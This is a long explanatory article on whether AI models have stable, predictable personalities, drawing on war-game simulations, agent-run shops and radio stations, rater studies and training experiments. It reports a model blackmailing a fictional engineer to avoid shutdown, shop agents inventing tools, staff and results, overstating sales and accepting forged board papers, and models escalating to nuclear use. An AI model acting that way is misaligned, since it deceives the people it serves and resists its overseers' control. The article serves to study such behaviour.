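| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading because the software simulated accidents from miscommunication and technical failure, sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower action that an accident then escalated. Gemini chose strategic war deliberately in its single case. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games, so they may have inflated the other columns too.

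All three models were aggressive by human standards. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession in any game.

GPT-5.2's restraint largely disappeared in games with a deadline. It reached tactical use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in every appearance with one. If deadlines had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900, and it went from losing all four games against rivals to winning six of eight. Claude's median peak stayed around 850 in both conditions, although it won all six of its games against rivals without a deadline and only two of six with one.

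It is less certain that the deadline itself caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including a threat to the regime's survival and fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that the two influences cannot be fully separated in these games. Running the same story with and without a time limit would separate them. GPT-5.2 also retained some restraint. It never chose all-out war and tried to confine one of its largest attacks to military targets.

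The models' forecasts of how aggressively their opponents would act provide a separate measure of trust. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points, while Claude and Gemini overestimated their opponents' aggression by 6 and 55 points respectively. GPT-5.2 was thus the most trusting model, and it was also the most restrained in games without a deadline. In one game, however, it showed restraint without trust, holding back even though it recognised that Claude was probably treating restraint as weakness.

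Claude was the hardest model to predict from its behaviour at low levels of escalation, where its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. It went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time at middle levels and 60 percent of the time at high levels.

An objection similar to the one about famous games arises here. The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, so the models may have been acting out Cold War history. Payne replies that a recognisable setting lets models use relevant knowledge, that each model played both sides, and that the same setting produced very different conduct. The last point is again the strongest.

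The assigned roles still partly explain why Gemini, which Payne calls "The Madman", described itself as unpredictable. The prompt described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated those words when it explained its own unpredictability. But Gemini also chose strategic war when the other models did not.

### Customers who ask for discounts

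An agent running a shop is supposed to serve the other party. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and prompted it to make a profit. Staff talked it into giving out numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, the agent agreed with the criticism and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

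Some of the agent's losses had causes other than giving way. It priced metal cubes below cost because it had not checked what they cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, which an agent that was only eager to please would have accepted. Its compliance also had limits, as it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

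A later instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, had better tools and a second agent acted as chief executive. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But some of the generosity shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. The chief executive also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them.

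The shop began to make money. Anthropic credits much of this to procedures that made the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. Staff had also grown tired of asking for deals, so the fall in discounts partly reflects fewer requests. The share of requests that the agent granted would be a better measure of how readily it gave in.

In a trial in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, a newer version of an AI agent running a shop was better than the first at refusing requests but still accepted forged documents. According to the newspaper's account, which To Vima republished, nearly 70 journalists had access to the shop. The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, cut all its prices to zero after a journalist cited an invented company rule, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had another agent as chief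 executive. It at first rejected requests for lower prices. Then a reporter produced forged board papers that suspended all profit-making, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

Models other than Claude also gave way to customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) draws on seven real vending machines, six models and more than 500 users, and concludes that "all our agents are very sycophantic". Agents gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it. Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and repeated the claim when an employee challenged it. The open model gpt-oss-20b invented a pricing team with four named members. In almost all the deception Andon Labs found in these shops, the agent made something up to satisfy a customer, whereas agents in the simulated business mostly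 lied to save money.

If every model behaves this way, compliance does not separate the models and does not belong in any one model's profile. Andon Labs gives examples but no rates for each model, so the models could still differ widely in how often they comply.

A poor bargain can also reflect weak negotiating skill. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade goods on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that stronger models got better prices and that the people with weaker agents did not notice. A weaker agent that paid too much would have looked more agreeable than a stronger one, even if both had bargained as hard as they could.

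### Where the labels hold and where they reverse

| Family | Repeated dilemma | Nuclear crisis | Real shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 Haiku: most forgiving | Sonnet 4: escalated steadily | Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5: gave way to customers |
| GPT | 4o-mini: cooperated first, usually retaliated | 5.2: restrained without a deadline, aggressive with one | GPT-5: invented a tool to satisfy a customer |
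| Gemini | 2.5 Flash: seldom forgave | 3 Flash: unpredictable, chose strategic war once | No published example |

The evidence for the label "aggressive" is strongest for Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least forgiving model in the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose all-out war. Gemini 3 Flash also broke rules at the highest rate in the simulated towns. But the label does not fit poker, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most cautious of six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash also cooperated in 92.5 percent of its moves when it played against other language models in the last tournament.

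GPT-4o-mini cooperated more in the tournaments when matches were likely to be short, but GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in the crisis games when there was a deadline. The studies tested different versions of GPT, and a known last turn is not the same as a high chance of ending at any moment. Even so, a user who expected GPT to be cooperative in the later crises because of the tournaments would have been badly wrong.

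Payne sees "striking parallels" between the personalities in his two studies, but the two descriptions of Claude do not match well. Payne and Alloui-Cros called Claude 3 Haiku the most forgiving of the three models, while Payne calls Claude Sonnet 4 "A Calculating Hawk". The change of version might explain this, but not the contrast between the crisis and the shops, because Sonnet 4 took part in both. It reached tactical nuclear use in 12 of its 14 appearances in the crisis, and it offered a shop customer a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar. One obvious difference is the role of the other party. Developers train models to help the people who talk to them, and a rival head of state is not asking for help. Saying that Sonnet 4 gives way to customers and presses its advantage against rivals fits both sets of results, and is narrower than calling it "cooperative" or "aggressive".

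## How observers assign personalities to models from their output

Payne chose the names "The Madman" and "A Calculating Hawk" after reading the records of the crisis games. Most descriptions of a model's personality are made in a similar way, often from much less material. An observer reads some output, notices its style and a few striking acts, picks a word that would suit a person who wrote and acted like that, and expects the model to keep behaving that way.

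### From a sample to an expectation

Striking acts are an unreliable basis for comparing models because they are rare. Suppose two models each post a dramatic plea for help once every five months on average. If the pleas occur independently, each model has a 37 percent chance of posting none in five months and a 63 percent chance of posting at least one. Someone who watched both models for five months would have about a 47 percent chance (2 × 0.63 × 0.37) of seeing pleas from only one of them, even though both are equally prone to posting them.

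A model's writing style is easy to sample, but it may come from the prompt. In one experiment in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, researchers used answers to a personality questionnaire to make GPT-4 write like an extrovert or an introvert. A person who met only one version could have called GPT-4 outgoing or reserved, depending on the version. People also felt more drawn to a chatbot that resembled them, so a warm description of a model may partly reflect the personality of the person who wrote it.

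Describing a model with a trait word implies things about it that nobody has checked. A reader may call an agent conscientious because it writes long, orderly notes, but the word also suggests that the agent keeps promises and checks its work. Zhao and colleagues' "responsible" factor, which rises with words such as "we" and "please", can lead readers to the same mistake.

Once observers have a label, they may also read new events in its light. Two long-running public experiments show how this happens in practice.

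### Eleven models in the AI Village

In the AI Village, which AI Digest opened in April 2025, four or more agents share a group chat, and each has its own computer and internet access. The organisers set goals such as completing as many games as possible in a week. After five months, Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* described the characters of the 11 models that had taken part, drawing on what AI Village's newsletter calls hundreds of hours of observation. The table separates some of the conduct she reported from the character she inferred.

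| Model | Reported conduct | Inferred character |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Invented a 93-person contact list, a phone and a budget; worked for weeks on a spreadsheet of 856 rows | Out of touch with reality, fond of spreadsheets |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kept to the assigned task but worked slowly | Earnest and nice |
| Claude Opus 4 | Won a contest to sell merchandise; overstated its results at least twofold | Its own biggest fan |
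| Gemini | Blamed software bugs for its failed clicks; published a plea for help; recorded a podcast | An ambitious, tortured soul |

Tekofsky wrote the sketches as entertainment and asked readers to pretend that each developer's models were a family. Some of her labels still have decent support. For example, o3 made things up in more than one task, inventing sales when the goal was to run a shop and contacts when the goal was to hold an event.

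The label "tortured" has much weaker support. Gemini reported mysterious bugs and wrote as if it were trapped, but the organisers found that it was mostly failing to click buttons. Its memory probably made this worse, because the agents write their own notes and reread them at every step. An agent with 37 recorded bugs tends to blame the next failed click on a bug too, and when a person explains that the software works, that adds only one line to dozens about bugs. Five months of complaints may therefore have grown out of a few early mistakes, and they are far from independent evidence.

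Other agents and people also shaped what the observers saw. Claude Opus 4 briefly presented itself as a villain from a fantasy game after a visitor to the group chat, which was then open to the public, gave it the idea. Gemini persuaded other agents that their computers were broken, and o3 sent them looking for things that did not exist. All 11 sketches come from this one continuing group, so the Village is a single run for comparing models. Some models took part in only a fraction of it. For example, Tekofsky called Grok 4 "surprisingly bland" after about a week.

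GPT-5 had only just joined, and one of its first acts was to create a spreadsheet, which Tekofsky described as true to its lineage. But many agents might start a project with a spreadsheet, and an observer who didn't already associate OpenAI's models with spreadsheets might not have noticed. To support the claim that OpenAI's models share this trait, Tekofsky would have needed to count how often the Claude and Gemini agents did the same.

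In one case, the organisers' expectations led them to a false conclusion. The agents could not find a file and asked for help. The organisers could not find it either and, because o3 often invented things, they assumed the agents had imagined it. The file did exist, but o3 had forgotten to name it. o3's record made the guess reasonable, but it was no substitute for searching the files.

### Four radio stations

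Andon Labs, the startup behind the simulated vending business, also gave four models a radio station each. Its *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 as the operators. Each station started with $20, enough to buy a few songs. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, the models received the same starting prompt and controlled the music, programming, finances and contact with listeners. They also had to find their own sponsors.

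The Decoder concluded that "four entirely different personalities" had emerged, with results from competent to unhinged. The stations' broadcasts, purchases and messages to listeners are documented, but the personalities are an inference from four runs, one per model. These runs can't show how much two stations operated by the same model would have differed. The stations started under identical conditions but soon had different listeners, sponsors and finances to respond to.

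The models probably changed as well. The six months before the post of 13 May 2026 began in November 2025, but Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Opus 4.7, only came out in February 2026. If the Claude station was on air for the full six months, its character must combine the output of at least two versions.

A radio host is also expected to have a distinctive manner, so the job encourages a model to put on a persona. A model that sounds reckless on air may still be careful with the station's money, and the spending records would be better evidence of how careful it is than the broadcasts.

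Andon Labs could test whether the stations reflect their models by giving each model three stations and asking listeners to sort all 12 into four groups of three. A random sort would have a 1 in 15,400 chance of getting every group right. Success would show that each model has a recognisable way of running a station, though listeners might be recognising favourite phrases rather than a personality.

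### Ratings by people and by other models

Formal observer ratings improve on informal sketches because several raters score the same material on fixed scales. In a study reported by Mainz University, ten people and six chatbots rated the personalities expressed in 140 self-descriptions, half written by people and half by language models. The human raters scored the models higher than the human writers on every trait examined, especially emotional stability.

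These ratings depend partly on what the models say about themselves, because the raters read self-descriptions. A model that calls itself calm will probably get a high rating for calmness. Higher scores on every trait could also result from a halo effect, in which one favourable impression raises all the ratings. The raters' own standards also affected the scores, since the chatbots rated the human authors higher for openness and self-esteem than the human raters did.

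The human raters correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a text 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the chatbots. Many raters therefore had a good idea that they were judging a machine, and their existing views of machines could have influenced their scores.

A name can have an even stronger influence. *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) predicted people's Big Five ratings of 226 public figures using only GPT-3's numerical representations of the figures' names. The predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.78 to 0.88. The correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.70 after controls for likability and demographics, so part of what a name conveys is whether people like its owner. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski,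 2024) later asked ChatGPT-4 to rate the same 226 people, and the model's ratings correlated with those of 600 human raters at 0.76 to 0.87.

A model that can reproduce a politician's reputation can presumably also reproduce the reputation of Claude or Grok. If it rates a transcript labelled with one of those names, its rating may repeat what people have written about that model, and two judges that learned the same reputation will agree with each other.

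Raters also find less variety than the sketches from the Village and the radio stations suggest. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, scored frontier models on 144 traits using Elo ratings, a method from chess that turns the results of many pairwise comparisons into one scale. In the usual chess version, an item with a rating d points higher wins a comparison with probability

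1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time. All the models came across as systematic, methodical and analytical, and all of them tended to suppress traits such as remorse and sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please).

The sycophancy result contrasts with Andon Labs' conclusion that all the agents in its real shops were "very sycophantic". The two teams tested different models and may have meant different things by the word. Elo ratings are also relative, so a model with a low sycophancy rating may still give way often. Still, an operator who relied on the personality ratings would have been poorly prepared for customers asking for discounts.

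Raters do better when they look for something specific. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used 809 measures, each with an observable criterion. A model judge applied them to 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. In the cases that human experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the judge's 83.3 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.667, or two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

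The judge therefore applies the criteria much as experts would, but this does not establish that any model has a fixed profile. The models' ranking changed with the benchmark, the user's age group and the weight given to each measure. The benchmark also covers only conversation, so a good score for supporting a user's decisions does not show how a model will treat a supplier or spend a budget.

Observers should measure some traits through conversation. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces a toolkit for measuring models' personality traits, mentions concerns about an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was verbose and used many emoji. Anyone can verify those traits by counting words and emoji.

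### Identifying a model from its text

Many users feel they can recognise a model from its writing, and experiments support them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected responses to the same kinds of prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

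The researchers then altered the responses to find out which features distinguished the models, and retrained and retested the classifier on each altered version.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
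| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone can identify the model behind most responses, since shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only about eight percentage points. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", for instance, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". But paraphrasing and translation replace many of those words and also lowered accuracy only slightly, so the models must differ in what they include as well.

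Sun, Yin and colleagues also had a language model compare pairs of responses and summarise the differences. It described ChatGPT as detailed and engaging, and Claude as concise and direct. These descriptions are relative to the two models compared, so Claude might have seemed wordy next to a terser model.

Newer models can recognise other models' writing without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers, then showed other models one text at a time and asked who had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35 percent of those from the other eight developers. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models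 for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that this may result from distillation, or training one model on another's output.

The models also explained their verdicts, for example by associating Gemini with clichés and invented quotes. Such explanations do not always show what a verdict depends on. In a related test, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 mentioned a date in the text, such as one before 2022, in 9.5 percent of its explanations for texts by people. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on the prose and at most four on the ideas, no more than when it repeated the test. A judge that calls a model "cautious" and cites a passage may likewise have reached its verdict for other reasons.

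### Why recognition does not predict conduct

A classifier can tell models apart by any recurring difference, however trivial. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to identify models from sequences of integers, which have no tone or manners. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers distinguished models that differed only in training details, such as their random starting values or the order of the data. Such details probably don't make one model honest and another dishonest, though they might affect conduct in small ways.

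Raters found that frontier models had converged on much the same personality, yet other models can tell the leading developers' texts apart almost perfectly. Both findings can be true if the models differ mainly in wording and choice of detail. Mistaking one model for another can also give readers the wrong expectations about its behaviour. Kimi K3 writes enough like Claude to pass for it, but Kimi K3 broke far fewer truces than Claude Opus 5 in the simulated vending games. A reader who relied on the resemblance would have had no reason to expect that gap, though the counts are weak evidence that the models' dispositions differ.

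Models do have individual tendencies that go beyond a writing style. *Machine individuality* (2026) analysed how ten models rated words on 14 scales and divided each rating into four parts:

rating = τ(word) + β(model) + ι(word, model) + ε

Here τ is the models' shared view of the word, β is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, ι is its particular view of that word, and ε is noise. If a model rates every word half a point above the other models, the difference is part of β, but if it does so only for "storm", the difference is part of ι. The shared view, τ, accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were best predicted by its own unusual ratings on other scales, so ι was not random. This is good evidence that models judge words in individual ways, but it does not show whether a model with unusual views of "storm" takes unusual risks.

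*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) studies something closer to conduct, because recommending a product can cost someone money. A single response was enough to identify the system that made the recommendation, but the systems' overall brand profiles did not transfer, so a system's average preferences in one setting can be a poor guide to its preferences in another, even when the system is easy to recognise.

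Recognising a model from its prose can still help predict its behaviour indirectly. If a shopkeeper works out that a supplier's emails come from Claude Opus 5, they can look up how that model behaved in the vending simulation and ask for proof of any rival quote. The prediction is then based on the model's past behaviour, and the prose serves only to identify the model. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) warns that the prompt and sampling settings can make a model harder to identify from its prose.

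### What a trait word claims

The evidence a label needs depends on what the observer means by it. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to treat a system as having beliefs and desires if doing so reliably predicts what it will do. A chess player can assume that a computer wants to protect its queen, and plan accordingly, without knowing anything about its circuits. On this view, "o3 makes things up" is a good description if it helps people predict o3's behaviour.

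In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They use the example of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A model playing the first role may not have settled on an object. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Observers may therefore be wrong to assume that a model's output comes from one fixed character.

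Microsoft's chatbot Sydney shows why it matters to distinguish a chatbot's manner from the model it runs on. According to St John's College, Cambridge, Sydney claimed at different times in 2023 to have spied on its developers, fallen in love with them and murdered them, and it urged a journalist to leave his wife. Sydney and its successor, Copilot, both ran on GPT-4. An observer who treated Sydney's manner as a trait of GPT-4 would have expected the same from Copilot.

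A character can do harm even if the model is only playing a role, because an agent that plays a swindler and has access to a real bank account can lose or steal real money. The role-play account is also compatible with Dennett's test, since a role that a model always plays in a given job is predictable in that job. But it gives a reason to expect predictions based on that role to fail when the prompt or the job changes.

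Critics of anthropomorphism object that trait words attribute human feelings and motives to software. The objection applies more strongly to "Gemini was in despair", which describes an inner state that the messages cannot establish, than to "Gemini published a plea for help", which describes an act. Even if a description avoids claims about feelings, a reader may still assume that a polite agent will be honest, and only a test of its conduct can show whether it is.

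### Checking a label

Hiding the models' names should keep raters from scoring them by reputation. *Two of the Three Biggest AI Chatbots Don't Know Their Own Personality*, published on discprofiles.eu, a site devoted to the DiSC personality profile, describes a small test of this kind. Three raters independently scored chatbots' messages for directness and focus without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The site then compared these scores with the chatbots' descriptions of their own style and concluded that two of the three did not know themselves. The test covered only communication style.

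Hiding model names may no longer be enough if the rater is also a model, because a capable model can work out the developer from the text. Paraphrasing the text first would probably help little, since a trained classifier still achieved 91.4 percent accuracy after paraphrasing. Researchers could instead give raters a plain list of actions, such as prices paid, refunds refused and files deleted. Raters might still recognise some models from their actions, just as coding agents can be recognised by how they edit files. Researchers should therefore also ask raters to guess the model and check whether those who guess correctly give different scores.

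Agreement between raters is necessary but easy to overvalue. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, the averages of two groups of ten comparable raters will correlate at about 0.81, according to the Spearman-Brown formula, so the average reliably summarizes what raters think of the transcripts they read. But if all the transcripts come from one run, adding more raters doesn't show how the model behaves in other runs.

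Predicting how an agent will behave on a new task is the most demanding test of a personality label. Raters could read six unnamed agents' records from a shop, rank the agents by honesty, and write down the ranking they expect in an insurance office before anyone runs that second task. Six agents have 720 possible orders, so a perfect forecast would be very unlikely by chance. The forecast should also be more accurate than one based only on how often each agent lied in the shop, because otherwise the personality label adds nothing to that count.

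A forecast based on GPT-5.4's bold play at poker, for example, would have failed in the Hong Kong trading contest.

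## What produces a model's profile and what changes it

Users could make such forecasts more safely if they knew where a model's habits come from and what can change them. A developer first trains a model to predict a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour through feedback from people or other models, practice on agentic tasks, and written principles about how it should act. Commercial models differ in all of these, so comparing Claude with GPT cannot show which part of training caused a difference in behaviour.

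Better evidence comes from experiments that train copies of one model and vary a single ingredient. Researchers have done this with training text, written principles and the rewards in agentic tasks. They still rely mostly on finished models to infer how human feedback contributes to the differences between developers' models.

### Training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AI affects how it behaves as an AI assistant. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One received ordinary web text, and another received the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

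Each model then answered 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful but useful one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
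| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40 to 6 percent is the most informative result, because the documents did not supply the answers to those questions. Part of the advantage remained after all four models had gone through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time on the first group of questions, compared with 9 percent for the model with good examples. But the model with bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so post-training does not simply preserve the effect of early text.

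The published margins of error cover different wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs, so they do not show how much two models trained on the same text would differ. The models were also small and only picked between two written options. The experiment shows that training text can produce a difference in such choices, but not that it is why Claude and Gemini act differently at work.

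### Written principles

In earlier tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in post-training. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, so in agentic situations the models fell back on expectations about AI that they had learned from pretraining text, including science fiction. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

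Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for preferred behaviour. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety exercises also reduced misconduct, even though the exercises did not require them.

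Training that explained the principles behind good behaviour reduced misconduct more than training that only showed the right action. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down a chance to misbehave, in scenarios much like the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3 percent. Conversations in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma worked at least as well, although the assistant did not face the dilemma itself.

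Training can also improve a model's behaviour in one kind of situation without changing it in others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate came close to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training scenarios. In Doris's terms, the training made good conduct stable but not consistent, so a buyer who looked only at the blackmail score would have overrated the model.

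### Writing a risk attitude into a model

Researchers can use the same approach to install a chosen trait. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes training 11 personas into three small open models from handwritten constitutions. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to risk attitude. Their reason was that a cautious AI with bad goals might accept a modest, certain payment for cooperating rather than gamble on rebellion.

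Their constitutions state the degree of caution exactly. An agent values an amount of money x at

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

with α = 0.01 per dollar. The certainty equivalent, CE, is the sure amount that the agent values as much as a gamble X:

CE = −(1/α) · ln E[e^(−αX)]

For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the expected value inside the logarithm is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5, or about 0.684. The certainty equivalent is therefore −100 × ln 0.684, or about $38. The agent should prefer a sure $40 to this gamble, but prefer the gamble to a sure $35.

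With the constitution in the prompt, two Gemma and two Qwen models all became cautious to a similar degree. Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model to behave the same way without the constitution in the prompt. After training, both Gemma models nearly matched their prompted behaviour on the standard gambles, while the Qwen models improved much less. The same principles and training procedure therefore produced different profiles, depending on the starting model.

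Statements of character such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on all four models than instructions about what to do in a given situation, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to choose smaller, earlier rewards. It also made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every gamble close to the point of indifference.

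### Feedback and rewards

Automated feedback can only teach what the grader can detect. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training transcripts using the preference model that normally supplies rewards for Claude, misconduct fell even less than it did with the simpler selection. They suspect the preference model judged agentic situations poorly. Feedback can also counteract earlier training. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, post-training improved the models that had behaved worst but made the best one slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples dealt with misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AI.

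None of these experiments varied human feedback by itself, but *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) provides causal evidence about rewards in agentic tasks. It found that models rewarded for breaking rules in coding tasks learned to break them, even when the models had been trained on principles that forbade it.

### Choices that the principles leave open

Principles can conflict, and models then have to resolve the conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic search for such conflicts by a team from Anthropic and partner organisations. The team drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier analysis had found in Claude's conversations. Three language models then wrote requests in which the two values of a pair pointed to different answers. One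 request was about whether an internet company should charge low-income communities less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

The researchers added versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values, because neutral questions are easy to answer blandly. This gave them more than 410,000 scenarios, of which they analysed about 300,000. Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 responded to them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), which the researchers used to score the responses.

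Disagreement was the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divided them more. If six models score 5 and the other six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. At least two models differed substantially in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. On the pricing question, for example, Claude Opus 4 argued for equity and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

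Some values clustered by developer:

- Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity.
- OpenAI models favoured efficiency and technical excellence.
- Gemini and Grok put more weight on emotional depth.

Other values did not cluster by developer. Business effectiveness, for example, varied between models by a factor of up to 4.5, with no pattern by company. The sample included only one Gemini model and one Grok model, too few to tell whether their preferences are shared across each developer's models or specific to those versions. The evidence for developer-level values is better for Anthropic and OpenAI, but Claude models produced the list of values and did most of the scoring, which may have favoured distinctions that Claude models treat as important.

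To link disagreement among models to gaps in their principles, the researchers compared the five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. All five violated it in 9.7 percent of the scenarios on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those on which they disagreed least. In some of these cases, the specification's own principles conflicted. For example, it tells models to assume that users mean well and also to withhold dangerous information, and these instructions conflict when a user requests risky material that might be for research.

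In other cases the specification permitted very different answers. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models declined, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges considered all five responses acceptable. A developer that wanted one kind of answer would have to specify it in the principles. Otherwise, other influences on the model would determine which kind it gave.

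The correlation does not prove that gaps cause the differences, because difficult requests may cause both disagreement and violations even where the principles are clear. The compliance ratings from the three judge models agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42). Zhang and colleagues accept that pretraining text and other parts of training may contribute. Their scenarios tested written answers, not conduct. Claude models stood out for expressing ethical responsibility, but later Claude versions withheld refunds in the vending simulation.

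### Traits as directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for traits in a model's internal activity. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To find a *persona vector*, researchers prompt the model to give some answers that show a trait and others that do not. They average the activations for each group and subtract:

v = average(with trait) − average(without trait)

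In a toy network with two numbers, subtracting an average of (1, 1) from an average of (3, 1) would give the vector (2, 0). Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait. Here, it would raise only the first number.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, July 2026) used this method to audit 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly each trait appeared, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a trait *natural* if it scored at least 70 without the vector and the vector added no more than 10 points. A trait was *steerable* if it started below 70 and the vector added at least 10 points. It was *intractable* if it started low and the vector hardly changed it, or if the method produced no usable vector.

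| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, with "evil" tested separately |
| Primary teaching (8) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

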